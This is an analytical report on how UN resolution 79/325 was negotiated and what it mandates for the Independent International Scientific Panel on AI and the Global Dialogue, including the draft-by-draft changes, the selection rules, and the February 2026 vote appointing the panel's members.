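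Business groups liked the small Expert Committee but wanted people from industry on it. The ICC argued that many breakthroughs in AI come from companies, so a panel without company scientists would lack practical knowledge. CCIA wanted both committees to be open to industry and protected against political interference. By contrast, ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, a civil society submission from February, proposed a panel of 50 to 100 members chosen through an independent nomination committee. Companies could not pay directly for anyone's participation, but they could pay into a trust fund. The panel would also develop benchmarks for AI systems and guidelines for assessing the effects of AI on human rights.

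Rev 1 limited the panel to synthesising and analysing existing research. The earlier elements paper would have let it "initiate targeted research" on gaps in capacity, and the Group of 77 wanted commissioned studies. The ICC had asked the co-facilitators to state clearly that the panel would do no new research, and CCIA had suggested similar wording. The change matched what these business groups wanted, but they may not have caused it, as the Advisory Body had also expected the panel mainly to collect others' work. Rev 1 also dropped "capabilities" from the list of things to assess, leaving opportunities, risks and impacts.

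On 28 April, three academics tried to reconcile the two camps. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed replacing the 40 elected individuals with a council of 40 member states. The Secretary-General would propose the experts, and the council would approve them and the annual report. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote, and two thirds of the council could rewrite the passage. The council was modelled on the governing bodies of the UN's civil aviation and atomic energy agencies, which have 36 and 35 member states.

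This would have solved one of the IPCC's problems, since no single government could have held up a sentence. It would also have let 27 governments overrule a finding on which every scientist agreed. The proposal barred experts from having direct ties to industry or government, a stricter rule than any in the official drafts, but their independence would have ended once the council took up the text. The co-facilitators did not adopt the proposal.

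### Rev 1 and the Plenary on AI

In rev 1, on 15 May, the co-facilitators merged the two committees into a single panel of 40 and moved the governments into a separate body. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes this "Plenary on AI" as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. The panel would report to it at those meetings, where governments would discuss the panel's work, give it input, and decide when and where to hold the next Dialogue.

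The Plenary would also help select the panel's members by electing half of the 20-person Independent Appointment Committee that chose them. It would elect ten committee members from candidates nominated by member states, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. If the committee voted by simple majority, neither group of ten could approve a list of panel members alone.

Rev 1 came closer than any other draft to what the Group of 77 had asked for. It proposed a standing body of governments, the Plenary, that would meet regularly and could give the scientists its views. It still fell short of the IPCC model, because the Plenary would not approve reports or elect the panel's leaders. Governments would also have only indirect influence over membership, by choosing half of the people who selected the scientists.

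Both bodies disappeared from the drafts within three weeks. The drafts do not show which delegations opposed them, but a plenary of governments was the kind of channel that, according to Oweke, richer states refused to accept. Cost may also have been a factor, since a new subsidiary organ needs meetings, interpreters and staff, and in rev 2 the co-facilitators confined all support for the panel to existing resources.

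Dropping the Plenary also left the UN panel without a body like those that set the IPCC's and IPBES's rules on conflicts of interest, review of drafts and decision-making. Governments could not agree on a detailed set of principles to put in the resolution instead. Oweke says they settled for a vague text out of political expediency and left the panel's own leaders to write the rules. This gives the panel's scientists more freedom than IPCC scientists have, but it also lets governments that dislike a report complain about rules they never approved.

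### Rev 2 and the dispute over the secretariat

Rev 2 of 4 June contains most of the final structure. Under this draft, the Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a "closed list" of 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly then appoints. He must give due consideration to nominations from member states and from others. Governments keep one yearly session of the Assembly, at which the panel reports on its work and hears their views. The panel publishes an annual summary report, and thematic briefs as it sees fit. In this draft, the co-facilitators added a requirement that the report be "non-prescriptive".

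The draft satisfied almost nobody. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published on 17 June, called it "a clear regression" because it dropped the appointment committee, gave states more weight in the selection and reduced the role of other participants. The Group of 77 and China had told the meeting that they could not support the draft. They wanted arrangements to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and they insisted on the primacy of member states. The largest bloc at the meeting was therefore asking for more state control of the panel, the opposite of what Global Partners Digital wanted. Global Partners Digital's complaint about state control was somewhat overstated, since governments gained the power of final appointment but lost the Plenary and their ten seats on the committee.

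The co-facilitators also removed the names of the UN bodies that were to staff the panel. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the text no longer named the digital office, ITU or UNESCO, and that the Secretary-General would instead draw on "system-wide capacities".

The names mattered because UN bodies compete. Oweke, who observed the talks from inside, describes entities with overlapping mandates on AI competing for a shrinking pool of donor money. Some lobbied governments to strengthen their mandates at others' expense, or gave procedural advice that favoured themselves. Governments were unwilling to give the digital office control of the panel, and wanted the UN to provide administration and logistics but stay out of the content of reports.

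Two civil society groups, ECNL and Global Partners Digital, wanted the digital office to serve as secretariat, alongside an advisory council that included the UN human rights office. The signatories of the April letter objected that the zero draft gave the human rights office no defined role. The Group of 77 had suggested in February that a dedicated office could coordinate the work, but in March it was still discussing the question internally.

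In rev 3 the co-facilitators added a reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a forum for the many UN bodies that work on AI. No single office prevailed, which protects the panel from being dominated by one. But it also means that a panel of part-time volunteers depends on what Oweke calls a fragmented system, and when something goes wrong it may be hard to tell which office should fix it.

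### How the non-military limit entered the text

Military AI first came up in the opening paragraph of rev 2, where the co-facilitators recalled that the Compact sets out commitments "in the non-military domain". Global Partners Digital already read this as a limit on the panel, though strictly the words applied only to the Compact.

By 24 June, the UN General Assembly's draft text (rev 3) applied the limit to the resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch on the development or use of AI for military purposes. It could still be argued that the panel, once it existed, could choose its own subjects. On 17 July, in rev 4, the co-facilitators therefore limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue themselves to the non-military domain. The final resolution keeps this wording almost unchanged.

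The limit began with the exclusion in the Compact, and negotiators tightened it in three steps over six weeks. The public record does not show which governments pressed for it. States with large armed forces had an obvious interest in it, and UN members already discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks in Geneva. Global Partners Digital objected that the limit might put many systems out of the panel's reach because they have both civilian and military uses. For example, the same software can plan routes for drones carrying medicine and for drones carrying explosives.

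### The last changes to the selection rules

After the Plenary on AI was dropped, delegations bargained over the instructions to the Secretary-General. In rev 3 the co-facilitators barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. They turned the request that candidates disclose conflicts of interest into a requirement, and they let the panel form working groups and consult outside experts. They also raised the number of sessions with the Assembly to as many as two a year. The panel would have met the Plenary that often, so the Group of 77 regained the frequency of meetings but not the Plenary itself.

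In Rev 4, by contrast, the co-facilitators deleted the special consideration for candidates nominated by member states and asked the Secretary-General to take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. They also replaced the cap on members of the same nationality with a cap of two members from the same company or university. A country with many strong institutions could then have had a large group on the panel, as long as its members were spread across different employers and the whole list was still geographically balanced.

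Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called rev 4 the final draft and wrote that they trusted governments would support it. The deadline for objections was 18 July. The text that the General Assembly adopted on 26 August differs from rev 4 in several places, so at least one government almost certainly objected. The adopted text restores due consideration for nominations from member states and applies the cap of two to nationality as well as affiliation.

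Iran's position at least shows why some governments cared about the first of these. Rahimi-Midani quotes its delegation as saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and writes that others quietly agreed. The restored clause gives Member States much less authority than that, because the Secretary-General has to consider their candidates but may reject them.

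### The declaration that became "common understandings"

The other late change concerned what governments would do with the evidence. In rev 1 the co-facilitators proposed that the General Assembly adopt a declaration on AI governance. The co-chairs of the Dialogue would hold consultations on it in years when the Dialogue met in New York. Rev 2 reduced the declaration to a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact. Rev 3 replaced the chapter with a separate Assembly resolution, for which the President would appoint new co-facilitators.

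Rev 4 restored the declaration in a more ambitious form. The co-facilitators of the Compact's review would lead intergovernmental negotiations on a text setting out "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". Companies, civil-society groups and others could endorse the text. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* treats the restored declaration as the main change in the draft.

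The final text no longer includes the declaration, the negotiations or the endorsements. Instead, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold consultations to agree on common understandings, which will feed into the review. These could be a few paragraphs that commit governments to little, whereas a declaration is a formal document that governments negotiate line by line and can cite as agreed language for years.

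The Group of 77 lost the most on this point. It had wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks, and it still listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its priorities on the day of adoption. Business and civil society had both argued against negotiated outcomes. The ICC thought that negotiating over wording would crowd out the exchange of practical experience, while the civil-society groups feared that governments would write rules on AI among themselves. The decision also affected the panel, because its report goes to the Dialogue, and a negotiated declaration would have given governments a fixed occasion for turning its findings into commitments.

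The table sets out the changes draft by draft.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | What governments may ask of the panel | What it publishes | UN support | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee | Dialogue may suggest subjects | Assessments at least yearly, briefs, early warnings | A secretariat within the UN | Not mentioned |
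| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Dialogue's co-chairs pass on suggestions | Annual report, assessments and technical briefs | Digital office, ITU and UNESCO | Not mentioned |
| Rev 1, 15 May | Appointment committee of 20, half elected by the Plenary on AI | Plenary gives input twice a year | Annual report and thematic briefs | Same three bodies | No limit in CADE's summary |
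| Rev 2, 4 June | Secretary-General recommends 40; Assembly appoints | Assembly gives views once a year | Same, with the report "non-prescriptive" | No body named | Compact described as non-military |
| Rev 3, 24 June | Same, with at most two per nationality | Assembly gives views up to twice a year | Same | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI named | Resolution limited to non-military AI |
| Rev 4, 17 July | Same, with at most two per affiliation; no special weight for states' nominees | Same, with the panel's co-chairs | Same | Same | Panel and Dialogue limited as well |
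| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Same, with at most two per nationality or affiliation; states' nominees get due consideration | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### The major powers at adoption

The European Union was content with the result. Speaking for the bloc on 26 August, Denmark said it had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to participants beyond governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. This fits Oweke's account of richer states resisting a government channel, in which they largely succeeded.

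China supported the UN process and had negotiated alongside the Group of 77. In its own statement, it also drew attention to the World AI Conference it had hosted in July, where it had launched an action plan on global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, as Rahimi-Midani reports.

The American position is harder to trace. Rahimi-Midani mentions only that the US delegation stressed the meaningful participation of women and girls, which reveals little about its view of the panel's design. Its conduct at the meeting is more informative. That morning, the United States demanded a recorded vote on another resolution, about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics. It complained of duplication and cast the only vote against, with 114 in favour. It could have forced a vote on the panel in the same way but chose not to, although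 it did force one on the list of members six months later.

The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus on adoption, although the panel lacked the plenary, elected bureau and commissioned studies that the group had proposed in the spring. It warned others not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to compromise on its core priorities. The first priority it named was support for building AI capacity in developing countries, followed by a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuation of both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

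## The mandate in resolution 79/325

The resolution that came out of these talks is four pages long. It has two unnumbered opening paragraphs and twelve numbered ones: three on the panel, five on the Dialogue, and four on capacity-building, staff, money and the review. Nearly everything the panel has to do is in paragraph 1.

### The annual report and the thematic briefs

The panel's main task is to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments" of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Under paragraph 1(a), these take the form of one annual "summary report including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". In the elements paper and the zero draft, briefs were separate publications, and the panel treats them that way too. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes them as coming "in addition to the annual report".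 Taken literally, though, "including" would make the briefs chapters of the annual report, and the panel could publish nothing between annual reports.

On this reading, the briefs are the only publications whose timing the panel controls. It also chooses their subjects, and no government has to request a brief or agree to one. The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Oweke points out that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The resolution sets no level of scrutiny for either, only general principles: independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation.

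The resolution also does not define "existing research", and the panel chose to read the term broadly. The sources for its July report include journal articles, preprints (papers posted before peer review), news stories and AI companies' own safety policies. The panel could have used only peer-reviewed articles, but these take months or years to appear, and by then developers have often replaced the systems the articles describe.

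In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) see a contradiction in how the panel uses evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. The request is fair, but a panel that may not run its own tests can only discount such evidence or leave it out.

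The phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" follows the IPCC, which has long described its own work in almost the same words. Governments disagree about how much advice the phrase allows. At the panel's first session with the Assembly, on 19 June 2026, the Group of 77 asked whether the coming report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. India and Switzerland warned against any policy prescription. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because they would quickly politicise it. The European Union asked what the panel would do when its findings clearly pointed to a need for action. He replied that the members had kept the limits of their mandate in mind throughout, but he didn't describe a method. This account of the session comes from UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an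 automatically generated record.

The July report comes close to giving advice in places. For example, the panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The wording is mild, but a UN body is suggesting a larger role for the UN. The United Nations University (2025) advises such scientific bodies to make their work directly applicable to decisions without prescribing policy. One way to do both is to compare what each policy option would cost, how much harm it would probably prevent, and how sure researchers are.

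### The panel's officers and its sessions with the Assembly

The panel's members elect two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. They may also elect as many as three vice-chairs. They must consider regional and gender balance when they choose these officers. Governments take no part in the election, whereas they elect the leaders of the IPCC. The Assembly set no term of office, and the only duty it named is for the co-chairs to take part in the Assembly's sessions on the panel's work. Vice-chairs are optional, and the list of members in the panel's July report shows none.

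The panel may set up working groups as needed, and it formed seven in 2026. It may also consult outside experts "informally". This keeps consultation simple, since the panel doesn't have to publish a call for evidence or reply to comments, but outside researchers have no right to a hearing.

The co-chairs update the Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The resolution doesn't require the panel to act on those views or answer them. About 35 delegations and groups of states spoke at the June session, where states had three minutes each and groups had five. The United States did not speak. The panel published its report twelve days after the session, so the comments could influence little besides its later work.

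The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from cybersecurity to education. Two of them, children and the environment, were also among the possible briefs that Ressa listed later in the meeting, but she said the panel had already discussed the subjects on her list. Governments can therefore propose subjects, but the panel decides whether to take them up. In its July report, the panel went further than it had to and said it was ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". No clause in the resolution lets a group of states set the panel a task, although the Assembly could do so in a new resolution.

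### Who can be a member

In paragraph 3, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He must look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. He must also take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, including developing countries, and give due consideration to states' nominees. These criteria leave him room for judgement, but there are firm limits on membership: no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN system.

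The Assembly receives exactly as many names as there are seats. It can refuse the list, but the resolution contains no procedure for replacing a single name. The resolution also does not define "affiliation", though many senior researchers have several. The UN's FAQ lists three organisations for Bengio: the Université de Montréal, the research institute Mila, and the nonprofit LawZero. If only a person's main employer counts, more than two people with ties to the same company or laboratory could sit on the panel.

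Unlike UN staff, employees of AI companies may serve. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

Members serve for three years. The final text omits the zero draft's provisions for renewal and staggered terms, so all 40 terms end together on 11 February 2029. If the Assembly appoints the next members that month and the Dialogue meets in May, as it will in 2027, the new panel will have about three months to produce a report. There are also no rules for removing a member or replacing one who resigns.

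Members serve "in their personal capacity". The UN has reinforced this by making them experts on mission, a legal status for people who work for the organisation without being its staff. According to the panel's July report, each member has promised not to accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. In theory, the promise also covers instructions from a member's employer.

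Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. Those the Assembly appoints must keep their disclosures up to date. Candidates must also commit to taking a substantial part in the panel's meetings, drafting and reviewing.

The Assembly did not say who should examine the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member should withdraw from a discussion. Paragraph 11 does require that voluntary contributions be public. Outsiders can therefore learn who funds the panel, but not necessarily which members own shares in an AI company.

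Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle such disclosures, from the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, to the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews them in confidence. They want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside, but they stress that they have found no evidence of capture by donors or companies. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the Advisory Body that first proposed the panel.

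Two months later, Ahmed (2026) made a more pointed accusation in a British news outlet. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed. Published declarations wouldn't necessarily settle such a dispute, but readers could at least check the claims against them.

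### The Dialogue and its calendar

Resolution 79/325 is also the legal basis of the Dialogue. In paragraph 4, the Assembly establishes it as a place for governments and "all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation on AI and share experience. The purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The Assembly lists seven subjects in particular:

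- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity, including computing power and skills
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- whether different approaches to governing AI can work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The Assembly gave the panel no such list of subjects, but the UN's FAQ uses several of them as examples of what the panel might study. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and the only document every meeting must produce is a summary by its co-chairs.

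The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. It began with an informal launch in New York on 25 September 2025. The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good Global Summit. The second will be in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals.

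Each meeting includes a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation of the panel's annual report and thematic discussions. The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs for 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs choose the main topics, so the resolution gives the panel no say in what governments discuss after hearing its report.

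The Assembly set no date for the panel's annual report, but it required the panel to present the report at the Dialogue, so the deadline depends on when the Dialogue's host event takes place. In 2026 the panel had 125 days between its first meeting and the opening of the Dialogue in Geneva. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists the second Dialogue for May 2027, ten months after the first.

### What the first report had to contain

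The resolution has no special provisions for a first report, such as allowing a preliminary version or a lighter report when the panel has only just started work. Under the general requirements, the panel must synthesise and analyse existing research, cover opportunities, risks and impacts, avoid prescribing policy and present the result at the Dialogue. The Assembly did not prescribe a length, structure, list of subjects, method or way of expressing uncertainty.

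It is unclear whether the panel met its obligation in 2026. Every Dialogue includes a presentation of "the annual report", and the first Dialogue was in July, so the natural reading is that an annual report was due by then. The FAQ describes the July text in advance as the "inaugural annual report". But Bengio told the Assembly in June that the July text would be a preliminary assessment and that the first annual report would come in 2027. A press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also dates the "first comprehensive report" to 2027. The panel's web page, however, calls the 2027 edition the "next annual report", which suggests that one had already appeared.

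In substance, the July report probably does what the Assembly asked. It synthesises existing research on opportunities, risks and impacts, and the resolution doesn't require it to be exhaustive. The label "preliminary" mainly lowered expectations for a text written in a few months. A government that wanted to criticise the panel could still argue that the panel had missed its first deadline.

### Where the findings go next

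When the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on the common understandings for the high-level review, they must take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. The Assembly doesn't mention the panel's report in this requirement, so the panel's findings will influence the understandings only if the co-chairs include them in a summary or someone brings them up in the talks.

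In paragraph 9, the Assembly also encourages but does not require UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity, for example through research or tailored assistance. Under the June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), the Assembly would have decided that the panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to this work with the agencies.

### Limits on subject, money and lifespan

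The restriction to non-military AI is in the first paragraph of the resolution's preamble, where resolutions usually give context, and no numbered paragraph repeats it. The wording covers the "activities of the Panel", and the panel accepts it as a binding limit, though a lawyer could argue that its placement makes it weaker than a numbered paragraph. At the June session, Russia insisted that the report stay purely within the non-military area, and Bengio agreed that the mandate required this.

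It is harder to define where military AI begins. The panel's July report excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain, but discusses the same danger from non-state actors. Bengio similarly said the panel may study cyberattacks when criminals or terrorists are responsible. The distinction depends on who uses a system. If an AI model can find weaknesses in software, the panel can describe the model's abilities and the threat from criminals, but not its use by an army.

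In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so it added no money or posts to the UN budget for the panel. It listed the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI among the UN capacities he could use, but didn't name a lead office. The UN digital office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, although governments were reluctant to put it in charge.

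For anything beyond this support, the panel depends on voluntary contributions. Paragraph 11 is addressed to states, the private sector, financial institutions, foundations and other donors, and mentions travel support for participants from developing countries. Donors must accept publicity, but the resolution doesn't specify whether the amounts and conditions must be public, and the panel's July report gives only donors' names. The resolution also doesn't stop an AI company from funding the panel that assesses its products. A ban on such funding would have been easy to write, since the resolution already bars UN staff from membership.

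*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a paper from the American think tank AEI, raises a further problem with this arrangement. Members are unpaid, so experts from poorer countries, whose employers may already be short of resources, could struggle to take part. The work takes considerable time, as most members attended two or three online meetings a week while writing the first report. Travel money helps with meetings in person, but it does not free a lecturer from teaching.

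The final limit is on the panel's lifespan. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during the high-level review. It could extend, rewrite or end them. If it decides nothing, the panel would presumably continue, because the resolution contains no expiry date. But the panel would still need 40 new members for 2029, and the Assembly has asked the Secretary-General for only one open call.

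The 2027 Dialogue is in May, during the Assembly's 81st session, while the review belongs to the 82nd, which opens in September, although the FAQ describes the two as coinciding. Governments will therefore have had the panel's 2027 report for at least four months when they decide on the panel's future.

### What the resolution leaves out

The resolution contains no rules of procedure and no instruction to write any, so the panel's officers have to devise them. By contrast, the EU's *Rules of procedure* (2025) require the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act to adopt rules by simple majority and in agreement with its secretariat. Those rules must cover voting, and the panel must review them at least every two years. The International AI Safety Report also has principles and procedures for its writers, which are available on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

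The UN panel settled one question of procedure before its first report. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority's view, and that a member who disagrees can have their dissent recorded at the end of the report. No member did so in 2026. Tucker and colleagues want more detail, including what level of agreement counts as consensus and how the panel treats minority views.

The resolution also doesn't require external peer review. Members must commit to "reviewing", but this means reading one another's drafts. The panel may ask outsiders to comment but doesn't have to, and nobody outside it has to approve the science. The IPCC learned the value of such checks after the press found errors in its fourth assessment report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. An independent review followed, according to a March 2026 IPCC document on its principles,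 and led to changes in how the organisation prepares reports, evaluates uncertainty and corrects mistakes. The IPCC already had written procedures to amend, whereas the UN panel would have to create a correction procedure in the middle of a similar controversy.

The Assembly did not give the panel access to company data. It couldn't have forced companies to share test results, but it could have encouraged them to, as it encourages them to give money. By contrast, the EU's AI Act lets its scientific panel ask the European Commission to request information from a developer. The UN panel has to rely on what companies publish or volunteer, so it may know least about the newest models, which are the ones governments most need independent advice on.

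The resolution does not contain the words "early warning", although the FAQ calls the panel an "early-warning system" and the delegates of Uganda and Indonesia used similar language in June. The Assembly also set no threshold for raising an alarm and did not require any government to respond to one.

### The IPCC and IPBES compared

In the IPCC and IPBES, governments first meet in a plenary to agree on a report's outline. Scientists then write several drafts, and outside experts and governments comment on them. At the end, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors are present and can resist wording that the evidence doesn't support. Governments accept the much longer full report without going through it line by line.

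The UN panel has no equivalent of these steps. The Assembly chose the panel's broad subject, "opportunities, risks and impacts", but the members decide which questions to ask within it and approve the answers themselves.

| | IPCC | IPBES | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, with advice from scientists | Governments, with advice from scientists | The panel, within the Assembly's mandate; states may make suggestions |
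| Who approves the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments approve the summary line by line | The panel's members |
| Who writes the rules | Plenary of governments | Plenary of governments | The panel, by default |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | About three years | One year |

Much of the difference in speed comes from review and approval. Oweke calls the long cycles infamous but credits them with leaving time for extensive review of drafts. A yearly report on AI can't be checked as thoroughly, even if the panel arranges outside review, and the thematic briefs may be checked even less.

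### Does distance from governments help or hurt?

The strongest reason for not having governments approve the text is that the countries with the most at stake would take part. According to the panel's July report, companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. If approval required consensus, as it does in the IPCC, either country could delay or weaken a finding about its own industry. Oweke writes that approval in the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

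The argument for involving governments, as in the 2025 talks, is that they can't easily dismiss findings they helped to produce. Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 states in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) and defended giving it power over the text as a way to win political support. They also argued that the panel would deal with a wider range of issues than a traditional scientific body does. This has some force, because whether AI threatens democracy or a culture is partly a question of values, and 40 experts have no special authority to settle it for everyone else.

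Governments that had approved the IPCC's summaries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and few of them openly dispute the basic science of climate change. But global emissions rose for decades after the IPCC's first report. Approval may secure agreement on the facts without producing much action. That might be enough for a panel that only has to inform a two-day discussion.

The case for keeping the panel at a distance from governments is stronger for a yearly report, because line-by-line approval would take up a large part of the ten months between the first two Dialogues, and governments can still argue about values at the Dialogue itself. But without their approval, the panel has to give governments another reason to trust its work, and the obvious one is an open method. At the June session, the United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and the European Union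 asked how it managed conflicts of interest. Ressa described ongoing disclosures and strict limits on who could see the panel's documents, but neither co-chair promised to publish the methodology.

Governments do not approve the panel's reports and cannot change them, but they still have influence over the panel because they appoint its members and can end its mandate at the review. If the May 2027 report angers several large states, they could seek to change or end that mandate within months.

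## The appointment of the 40 members in February 2026

After the resolution passed, the UN issued an open call for candidates on 25 September 2025. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by vote on 12 February 2026, less than five months later.

### The open call and the review

Scientists could apply without a government nomination. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, they had to fill in an online form and email a CV of up to three pages by 31 October. The UN accepted applications only in English, one of its six official languages. Anyone who missed either step was ineligible, so scientists nominated by a government presumably had to complete both as well.

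The call invited specialists in areas of AI such as robotics, language and safety, and people who use AI in medicine, farming or transport. It also invited people who study AI's effects on society, the economy and the environment, or who work on ethics, international law and public policy.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's FAQ, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

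ITU, UNESCO and the UN digital office then carried out what *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* calls an "independent review". The review was independent of governments and companies, but not of the UN. Amandeep Gill, who heads the digital office, is Guterres's envoy on technology. All three organisations helped to choose the panel's members and also supply staff to its secretariat.

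The co-facilitators dropped the appointment committee proposed in rev 1, and the resolution left the selection method to the Secretary-General. According to the FAQ, reviewers first assessed every candidate on merit, and the UN then picked 40 with the resolution's other criteria in mind. The FAQ doesn't say who made the final choice, how long the shortlist was or which of the 40 had government backing.

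According to a United Nations transcript, the Assembly added the appointment to its agenda in December 2025. Guterres sent the Assembly his list of 40 nominees on 4 February, which gave governments eight days to look into them before the vote.

Guterres presented the list to journalists the same day. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he promised expertise in machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights. A South African reporter pointed out that the resolution provides for support only "within existing resources" and that the UN was running out of money. Guterres replied that he was sure funding could be found for something of global interest.

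Gill had to explain how people from rival countries would agree. According to *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (Lennon, 2026), he answered that scientists had worked together on international problems even during the Cold War. That is true of some subjects, but Cold War scientists did not usually have to write a joint annual report on an industry in which their governments were competing.

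### The vote of 12 February

The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The whole meeting, which also covered two other matters, lasted only 41 minutes, according to the United Nations' *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026).

The remaining 72 member states did not vote, and the UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason. The 117 votes in favour were still a majority of the full membership. AP reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

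Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, explained the American position before the vote. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her only objection to the list itself was that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

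Ukraine had a much narrower objection, to a single candidate, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but abstained because of his candidacy. According to its delegate, Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and therefore a possible conflict of interest.

The UN's summary contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Both belong to the Group of 77, which had just endorsed the list in a joint statement, so the bloc's support was not unanimous.

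Uruguay delivered that statement, in which the Group of 77 regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter" and asked that the panel's findings inform the Dialogue. The Group did not answer the American arguments about sovereignty, and neither did most other supporters, who spoke mainly about what they wanted from the new members. China asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called on the members to protect the panel's independence.

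Two speakers came closer to replying. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries dependent on one another and requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Mexico's representative defended the selection, praising the "reflection and diligence" behind it and the range of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development on the list, but he regretted that the vote was on the list as a whole.

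### What the Assembly decided

The Assembly decided only who would sit on the panel until 11 February 2029. If it had rejected the proposed members, the panel's mandate would have stayed the same, but the panel would have had no members, and Guterres would presumably have had to submit another list.

Ukraine objected to only one of the 40 names, but the Assembly had to vote on the list as a whole. By abstaining, Ukraine could register its objection without opposing the panel.

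At the press conference on 4 February, a reporter asked about the use of AI in Gaza. Guterres replied that the weaponisation of AI was a major concern and that he hoped the panel would help clarify what was happening. However, the UN General Assembly had ruled out such work the previous August, when it confined the panel's activities to the non-military domain.

### The change in the American position

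In August 2025 the United States let the resolution pass without a vote, and the United Nations summary of that meeting reports no American objection to the panel. Six months later the US delegation objected to the panel's existence, although only its membership was being decided.

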